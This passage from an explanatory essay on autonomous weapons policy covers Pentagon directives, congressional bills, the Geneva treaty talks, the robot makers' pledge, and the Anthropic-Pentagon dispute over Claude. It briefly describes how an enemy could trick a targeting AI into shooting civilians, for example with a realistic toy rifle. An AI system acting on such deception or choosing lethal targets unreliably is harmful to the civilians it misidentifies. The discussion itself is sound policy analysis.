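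The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was apparently no public report of a revised directive, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. A secret replacement seems unlikely, because the Pentagon published both the 2012 and 2023 versions. But Memorandum 11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the government's new rules may not be public.

In late June, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance the armed services share for choosing what to attack. The Russian outlets Life.ru and Sputnik relayed the story in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) and *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). According to Sputnik, the doctrine stresses that humans initiate action under current rules, but describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. It adds that the speed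 of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might require fully autonomous systems.

Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its version is a Chinese translation, so it isn't a good guide to the exact wording. Even if accurate, the summary describes what the military might need later and doesn't approve any weapon now. It does suggest that American planners take seriously the same possibility that Pathak does.

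### What Congress has proposed

Congress could write parts of the directive into law so that the Pentagon couldn't drop them by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would do this for the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

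It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, so that if Phantom mistook a broom for a rifle, investigators could find out why. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

These rules came from Democrats, mainly Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. As the Arms Control Association describes the bill, it would not require a person to approve each attack. The bill would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a stricter ban, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, that would also have kept AI out of nuclear targeting.

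More rules also mean more testing, and the Pentagon may have fewer people to do it. The committee gave much of the work to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

A House subcommittee took a somewhat different approach in May, before Trump signed Memorandum 11. Its draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would order the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and set requirements for approval, testing and human involvement according to risk. The Pentagon would write most of the details.

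The bills then ran into disputes largely unrelated to robots. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version on 14 July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that House Republicans had also arranged to attach a contested voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate.

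Congress does not seem to have produced a final defense bill by early December. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the bill by its Senate number. The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons therefore remain a proposal, and negotiators could still change or drop them.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command would both buy and use drones and robots, so that troops and engineers could adapt the machines quickly. Hegseth called this the lesson of Ukraine. He also announced new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous systems.

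A full new command needs legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included permission for a robotics command in its bill, but the Pentagon isn't counting on Congress to finish in time. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a 30 November memo under which Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law. The memo set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to Trump and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

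The command would make it easier for the military to buy and use robots, but it wouldn't change who may approve an autonomous weapon. It also may not help Foundation. The command's mission is to provide large numbers of cost-effective uncrewed weapons and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. A Phantom, at roughly $150,000, would have to compete with much cheaper small drones.

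### The government's reasons

Some of the reasons in Memorandum 11 are close to Pathak's. The White House argues that AI can protect American troops and allow precise attacks that harm fewer civilians. It also argues that rivals are already using autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, so the United States has to keep its technological lead. As with Pathak's argument, the first two reasons also apply to a remotely controlled robot.

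The United States has argued more directly for autonomy at the UN, describing human judgment in war as "often flawed". Arkin makes a similar argument, and both depend on whether engineers can build a machine that performs better than the soldiers it replaces.

But the people who design, approve and deploy the machine have flawed judgment too. The government's best reply is that they can judge under better conditions. A soldier entering the back room has perhaps two seconds, while officials can spend months on test results and ask for another test if they aren't satisfied. But nobody reviewing Phantom in Washington can know who will be in that room. They can judge how well it usually tells rifles from brooms, but not whether a particular long object there is a rifle.

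Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, argues that autonomy moves the last point of human responsibility but doesn't remove it. For example, a pilot who fires a homing missile can't approve its final turn towards an enemy aircraft, but has still decided to launch it. With an autonomous Phantom, the last human decision might be the commander's order to send it into the house.

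This is a good answer to the claim that nobody decides anything once a weapon is autonomous, but how reassuring it is depends on what the commander knows. The pilot has normally identified a particular aircraft, which leaves little for the missile to decide, but the commander outside the house may know only that someone fired from a window an hour ago. The earlier the last human decision comes, the more the software has to work out, and the harder it is for the commander to foresee what it will do. A later section discusses whether the law could fairly hold that commander responsible.

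### Gallego's questions about friendly fire

A week after Trump signed Memorandum 11, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the danger of rushing the revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

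His most original concern was that an enemy might cause such an accident on purpose. The United States depends on other countries for bases and for permission to fly over their territory. If an American robot killed local civilians, the host government might withdraw that permission. An enemy could therefore gain more by tricking a robot into shooting the wrong people than by destroying it. For example, an agent who knew what Phantom treats as a threat might leave a realistic toy rifle near a school on its patrol route.

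Human soldiers also fall for tricks, but a trick that fools one Phantom may fool every Phantom with the same software, and an enemy can try it again before engineers find the cause. The 2023 directive addresses this by requiring protection against tampering and tests against adaptive enemies, though a hurried revision could weaken those requirements. Gallego's letter gives a military reason for careful testing, which may persuade Hegseth more than a moral one. It isn't evidence that the new version will be less safe, because nobody outside the Pentagon had seen the text when he wrote it.

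### Definitions that leave room for argument

Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions more than a complete rewrite. One unclear point is how long a target group remains specific. Suppose scouts see a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a drone swarm to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones may look for any nearby tank that might have belonged to the formation, the software is making much of the decision that the operator was supposed to make.

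People are harder to keep track of than tanks. An operator might see three armed men run into a house and select them as a group. When Phantom reaches the back room, it finds three people, but two of the armed men may have left through another door, and two of the people in the room may live there. Phantom is still attacking the group that a human selected only if these are the same three people. The current definition doesn't set a time limit after which the operator must look again.

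Another difficulty is that a weapon may be capable of more autonomy than the military uses. The weapons company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", because the drone can carry out a whole mission while someone supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that a person still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

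The directive's definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon "can" select and attack targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. A Phantom with software that could choose targets would fit both definitions if its operators had orders not to use that software. The Army could then treat it as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review, as long as it didn't intend to use the autonomous mode. A commander would need approval to switch that mode on, but the robots would already be in the field, and in an emergency the commander would be strongly tempted to do it without approval.

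Some of the most important decisions may also be made outside the weapon. The AI company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI agents combine information from many sources, plan attacks and suggest them to commanders. A person might remotely control every Phantom and fire every shot, but send the robots only to houses an AI system had picked. Just Security points out that it isn't clear where such a system would fit in a directive about weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would deal with this by extending the Pentagon's policies to AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force.

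## The case for an international ban

Directive 3000.09 lets senior Pentagon officials approve an autonomous Phantom. Opponents of such weapons want a treaty that would take that choice away from every government that joins. They include the UN Secretary-General, the Pope, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and a coalition of campaign groups. Most of them want to ban only some autonomous weapons, despite the slogan "stop killer robots".

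### What the opponents object to

In a July 2026 Geneva speech that was mostly about civilian AI, Guterres described killer robots as machines that select a target and take a life "without human control and judgment" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He called this "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable", said international law must ban it, and asked governments not to "wait for atrocity to act". He had used nearly the same words in May 2025, in a message published by the United Nations that also called for a binding treaty by 2026.

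In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV addressed autonomous weapons in his first encyclical (a letter that sets out Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*, Leo wrote that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, because moral judgment involves conscience and recognising the other as a person. He also worried that if autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, governments may stop treating force as a last resort.

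The American bishops' conference, the USCCB, drew three conditions from the encyclical. A human must always be accountable through a clear chain of responsibility, lethal force must stay under human control, and countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians. In an earlier message reported by GMA Network, Leo accused political and military leaders of a growing tendency to "shirk responsibility" by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines.

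The Red Cross and the UN jointly called for new rules on autonomous weapons in August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Farge, covering the appeal for Reuters, also reported the fear that mistakes by such weapons would be harder to prosecute as war crimes.

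Campaigners share that fear. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013, according to its *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argued that nobody can properly answer for an attack without meaningful human control over the weapon, and that such control depends partly on users understanding how the weapon works. If an officer knew only that Phantom "finds threats", it would be hard to blame them for the death of a resident holding a broom. If the officer knew that the robot confused brooms with rifles in dim light, they could decide not to send it in at night, and would have to answer for sending it anyway.

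Another objection concerns who would suffer from the machines' mistakes. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post on the Red Cross's blog, Owuamanam (2026) warned that automated force would fall hardest on the people least able to build such weapons or resist them. In his argument about the first soldier through the door, Pathak counts lives on the side that owns the robots. Owuamanam, a Jesuit who draws on humanitarian work in the Global South, is more concerned with the people inside the buildings the robots enter.

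### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Most of these opponents support some version of a two-part treaty that would ban the most dangerous autonomous weapons and restrict the others. In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, "either by design or in practice", and weapons that their users can't fully understand, predict, explain and control, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Guterres asked the same month for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", so his July demand for a ban doesn't mean that he wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons.

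The Red Cross has recommended the same two bans since 2021. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on what they may attack, how long and over what area they may operate, and how many attacks they may make. It also wants militaries to keep these weapons away from civilians and under the supervision of a person who can step in and switch them off.

The reason for banning unpredictable weapons is that a commander has to judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful. Suppose Phantom's software keeps learning from its missions. The Army tests the robot in March, but by June it reacts differently to people who run. A commander who sends it into a house in June can't use the March results to judge whom it is likely to shoot.

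The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because even predictable ones can do terrible harm. A robot that shot everyone holding a long object would be predictable, but it would kill residents carrying brooms. A missile flying towards a ship remains a lawful target until it hits or misses, but a person's status can change in a second, for instance when a fighter drops his rifle. The robot would have to judge his intentions as well as identify what he is holding.

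Supporters of a treaty disagree about what it should prohibit. A weapon that finds and destroys tanks by itself will usually kill the crews. Under the Red Cross's proposal, it could be legal within strict limits, because it targets tanks rather than people. Leo's rule seems stricter, since attacking an occupied tank is also a lethal decision. The best defence of the Red Cross's position is the practical point that civilians don't drive tanks, so identifying a tank mostly settles whether a machine may attack it. But crews can surrender, and a machine may fail to detect that they have.

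### Where Phantom and a ship's gun would fall

An armed Phantom could fall under the ban or outside the treaty altogether, depending on its software and what it shoots at.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Under the two-part proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom that decides by itself which people to shoot | Software | Banned |
| Phantom that marks people and waits for approval | A person, on the software's suggestion | Allowed if the person has real control over each attack |
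| Phantom under remote control | The operator | Allowed under the ordinary law of war |
| Phantom that fires by itself at drones | Software, but only against objects | Allowed within limits |
| Ship's gun that fires by itself at missiles | Software, but only against objects | Allowed within limits |

The ban would cover an autonomous Phantom even if somebody were watching it and could stop it, because the software would still choose whom to shoot. Good test results help a weapon win approval under the Pentagon's rules, but the ban would cover any autonomous robot that targets people, however accurate it was.

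In the earlier example with invented numbers, waiting for approval led to more deaths than firing at once when the software was accurate and a soldier was close behind. A ban this strict would require the robot to wait even then, and even if a hostage was already in the room. Supporters of the ban have to accept some losses like this, or argue that an emergency exception would soon be used so often that the ban would restrict little.

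The proposal would still let Foundation sell as many remote-controlled armed humanoids as armies wanted to buy, because it restricts who chooses the target and doesn't treat a human-shaped robot differently from a drone. A robot that waits for an operator's approval is harder to judge. Campaigners would say that an operator with two seconds and one blurred picture lacks meaningful control, even though a person pressed the button. The operator does make the decision if they can look again, ask for another camera angle and refuse.

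A ship's gun, such as the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, is the easiest case for limited autonomy. It guards a known area, shoots at fast objects that look very little like civilians, and is supervised by a crew. The same gun could break the rules if a captain set it to fire automatically at small boats outside a fishing port, because civilians would be all around it and it would in practice be targeting people.

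The treaty under discussion in Geneva might not apply to the border robots that Pathak has offered to arm. It would be part of the law of war, which governs armed conflict, and patrolling a border is normally a police matter.

### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Governments mostly agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. As Global Issues noted, 152 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to that effect in December 2023, with four against and 11 abstaining. Governments disagree about whether that law is enough. According to Jurist, Russia argued at the November 2026 conference that existing law already governs these technologies. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty ban.

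The argument for relying on existing law is serious. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. A commander who sends Phantom into a family home knowing that it can't tell a rifle from a broom would already be breaking the law. Many governments must also review new weapons before using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) itself pointed out that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires this.

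A new treaty would add little if it only repeated these duties, and a stricter one would forbid some weapons that might comply with the law. If Arkin is right that robots could eventually comply better than soldiers do, permanently banning them from targeting people could lead to more civilian deaths. Duncan reported that an American official told the UN group in 2026 that it should not develop a standard that "stigmatizes innovation".

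Most governments at the conference answered that the law's drafters hadn't had automated targeting in mind. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check a target, but it doesn't specify whether a person must do the checking, or when. One government could decide that months of testing and a commander's order are enough, while another could decide that somebody must look at the man with the long object in the back room before the robot fires. Both could say they were following the law, and no treaty provision would settle the matter.

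Each government carries out its own weapons reviews, usually in private, so the reviews don't set a common standard. A Phantom that wrongly shot someone in one of every 1,000 rooms might pass in one country and fail in another, and the public might not hear about either result.

A specific ban would be easier to apply than the general rules of war, because nobody would need to estimate a weapon's error rate to decide whether it is legal. Governments have banned specific weapons before, even though the law of war already forbade indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely, and in 1997 many of them banned anti-personnel mines.

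But only a clear rule has this advantage. "Autonomous weapons may not target people" is fairly clear, but a treaty built mainly on the vaguer phrase "meaningful human control" could lead to the same arguments that the Pentagon's word "appropriate" has caused. The Geneva talks have also tended to focus on a narrower ban, covering only weapons that can't comply with existing law. Under that ban, an autonomous Phantom would be legal wherever a government judged that it could comply, which is close to the present situation.

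The two proposed bans also need different arguments. The ban on unpredictable weapons would matter less as engineers made weapons more reliable. But a ban on targeting people would apply however good the software became, so its supporters can't rely only on the errors that software makes today. They have to argue either that a machine should never decide to kill a person, or that there is good reason to doubt governments will judge their own robots honestly.

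### From informal meetings to a draft text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members first agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016.

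Successive conferences gave the group slightly more ambitious tasks. In December 2021, it was told to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, the members asked for something closer to a treaty, telling the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). An instrument can be a binding treaty or a declaration without legal force. The group had until the end of 2026 to report. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* noted that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that the members had hoped it would finish before the end of 2025.

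The group worked from a draft known as the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes one such round, which the chair held online in January 2026 with observers such as civil society groups and countries outside the CCW. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, the campaign's count had risen to over 70, including 66 CCW members.

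In a statement to the group's last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) backed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations. It urged states to adopt the text as it stood or in a stronger form, and warned that anything less would undo the progress made in 12 years of discussion. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Seventh Review Conference then had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations based on the group's work.

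### The November 2026 conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. A group of seven countries wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's reporting. The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

Stop Killer Robots published its own tally halfway through the week, titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. Some of them may not be CCW members, since the campaign's August count included a few non-members. Even so, other reports also found a large majority in favour.

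A majority wasn't enough, because any member could block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Politico and NPR, reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Russia also blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

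Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel joined Russia and the United States in resisting binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and optional parts. In the final hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat.

Negotiators announced a deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Under the new mandate, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, again by consensus. The members put off deciding whether to make it legally binding until the drafting is finished. Politico reported that the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument.

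### A step forward or two lost years

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result a success. The Swiss foreign ministry's press release described the agreement to start drafting as "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The Swiss also argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

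Stop Killer Robots called the agreement a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that Human Rights Watch found the results "disappointing". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding treaty. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had missed his deadline.

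The wording of the mandates gives the Swiss some support. The group has moved from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to an instrument itself, and Russia and the United States accepted each step. The campaigners have the better argument about what may happen next. The states that resisted binding rules in 2026 can resist them again in 2028, and until then no government has to change anything it does with autonomous weapons. The CCW's record isn't encouraging either. As Bot Mutiny relayed from the Guardian, it hasn't produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (Its members did agree on a protocol in 2003, but that one mainly deals with clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

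Governments that want a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only on weaker limits. Russia couldn't veto such a treaty, but neither Russia nor the United States would have to join it, and neither has joined the mine ban. A separate treaty might therefore keep Foundation from selling an autonomous Phantom to Belgium or Ireland while leaving the US Army free to buy one.

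## The case that AI is not reliable enough yet

Some engineers and companies accept at least some military work but don't want today's AI to decide whom to kill. Ryan Gariepy, a Canadian engineer, took this position early. He founded Clearpath Robotics in 2009, and five years later it became the first robotics company to join the international campaign against autonomous weapons, according to Duncan. Clearpath was doing research for militaries at the time and continued to do so.

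"The technology is not ready yet," Gariepy told Duncan. "They fail in unexpected ways." He asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email. Probably few would, although the worst result might be an embarrassing message to a client. The sender could apologise for that, but nobody can undo a shot.

A commander can plan around a fault that testers have found, for example by keeping Phantom out of dark rooms, but not around one that first appears during an operation. This is why Gariepy's word "unexpected" matters. He doesn't seem to rely on this argument alone, since the campaign he joined wants to ban some autonomous weapons however well they work.

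### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree) promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to look into customers' plans where they could. They said they did not object to the technology that governments already used to defend themselves.

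The pledge's signatories worried that people would misuse armed robots and that the public would stop trusting robots in general, more than about reliability. A Phantom with a rifle would break the pledge even if an operator aimed and fired every shot. But a company that makes missiles with autonomous targeting could sign it without changing anything, because a missile isn't a general-purpose robot.

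None of the six appears to have sold an armed robot, but they can't fully control what buyers do. In May 2024, Chinese troops at an exercise in Cambodia displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree models. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. That may be true, since anyone can buy its robots commercially. If so, the pledge did little to keep them from an army that wanted to arm them.

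Pathak's complaint that China doesn't share the pledge is only partly right. Unitree, a Chinese company, signed it, but the Chinese army evidently didn't feel bound by that.

### What Anthropic refused

The best-known refusal on grounds of reliability came from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. American agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, and reportedly in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

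Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these exclusions became a problem in autumn 2025, when the two sides were discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January memorandum then required such language from all the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

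Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which also need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He still called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital" and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department hadn't accepted.

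This is a narrow claim. Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions and carry out tasks. A ship's gun with much simpler software might be very reliable at shooting down missiles, even if Claude can't be trusted to choose targets. Amodei also defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so it isn't clear whether he would include a Phantom that fires by itself while somebody watches. The Pentagon's definition treats such a robot as autonomous.

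### How the Pentagon responded

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government didn't dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

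At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

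The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, argued in a supporting memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing how to use Anthropic's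 newer model, Mythos, which would be odd if they thought the company was a saboteur.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider further reliance on Claude a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). He thought it was the defense secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

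Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges clearly disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's account of the danger. The litigation is about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, and neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets. A final win for either side therefore wouldn't show who was right about reliability.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The court had apparently not decided by early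 December, so one designation was still in force and the other was not.

In September, without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic's refusal may keep Claude out of a weapon, but it doesn't stop the weapon's maker from using another company's model.

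### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it had nevertheless secured protections against the use of its systems in autonomous weapons. Duncan, whose article first ran on 20 July 2026, reported that OpenAI had published principles that month in which it promised not to support weapons that lack "appropriate levels of human authorization" and operating limits set by people.

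The word "appropriate" raises the same difficulty here as in Directive 3000.09. Suppose a commander authorises Phantom to search one house for 20 minutes and to shoot anyone who threatens it. The commander has set the mission's limits, but the software still chooses whom to shoot. The quoted wording would let OpenAI argue either that this meets its principles or that a house full of strangers calls for a person's approval of each shot. Anthropic's exclusion would rule out this use of Claude, at least if nobody was supervising the robot.

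In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". He was hardly a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival and the Pentagon had said hours earlier that it would cut ties with his own company. Anthropic's limits also had no technical enforcement. They were promises in a contract, and Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon kept them. Anthropic's limits were worded more clearly than OpenAI's, but both companies depended on the Pentagon's honesty.

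Many people in the industry disliked the Pentagon's demands. Duncan reported a wave of protests and a handful of resignations, including that of a top robotics expert at OpenAI. Demonstrators left body bags outside the company's San Francisco office. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, which makes their support more significant, though it doesn't show how most of their colleagues felt.

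### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main reply is about who controls the military, not whether Claude is reliable. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the military couldn't depend on a critical supplier that kept control over lawful uses of its product.

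There is a good democratic argument against letting Anthropic limit how the military uses its software. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and an officer in a battle shouldn't have to work out what a software contract permits. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If they did propose that, it would be useless to a soldier with 30 seconds to act. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

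The Pentagon also argued that the limits were unnecessary because law and policy already covered them. This is unconvincing for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets. A contract allowing every lawful use would therefore let the Pentagon use Claude to run one. If the Pentagon had no plans for such a weapon, Anthropic's exclusion would have had little immediate effect, but the Pentagon would have had to renegotiate before changing those plans.

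Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic was describing the limits of its own product. He told Michael in January that the proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the department's operations. He also accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and repeatedly offered to help it switch.

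An engine maker that considers its engine unsafe above a certain temperature would usually warn the air force and leave the decision to it, whereas Anthropic wanted a binding promise. Unreliability alone is a better reason for a warning than for a promise. To justify the promise, Amodei needs his further claim that a company shouldn't knowingly supply something that puts soldiers and civilians at risk, even if the customer accepts that risk. The Pentagon could reasonably refuse to buy on those terms, but that doesn't mean it could punish Anthropic for offering them, which is the issue in the court cases.

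Pathak would object to limits set by either a company or a treaty, since he thinks they restrain only the side that accepts them. He could cite the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Just Security, it can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. This suggests that Russia isn't waiting for the technology to mature, though it doesn't show that the V2U chooses its targets well. Amodei and Pathak both think fully autonomous weapons may be needed, but they disagree about how soon and about whether AI developers should be able to restrict the use of their technology.

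### What would count as ready

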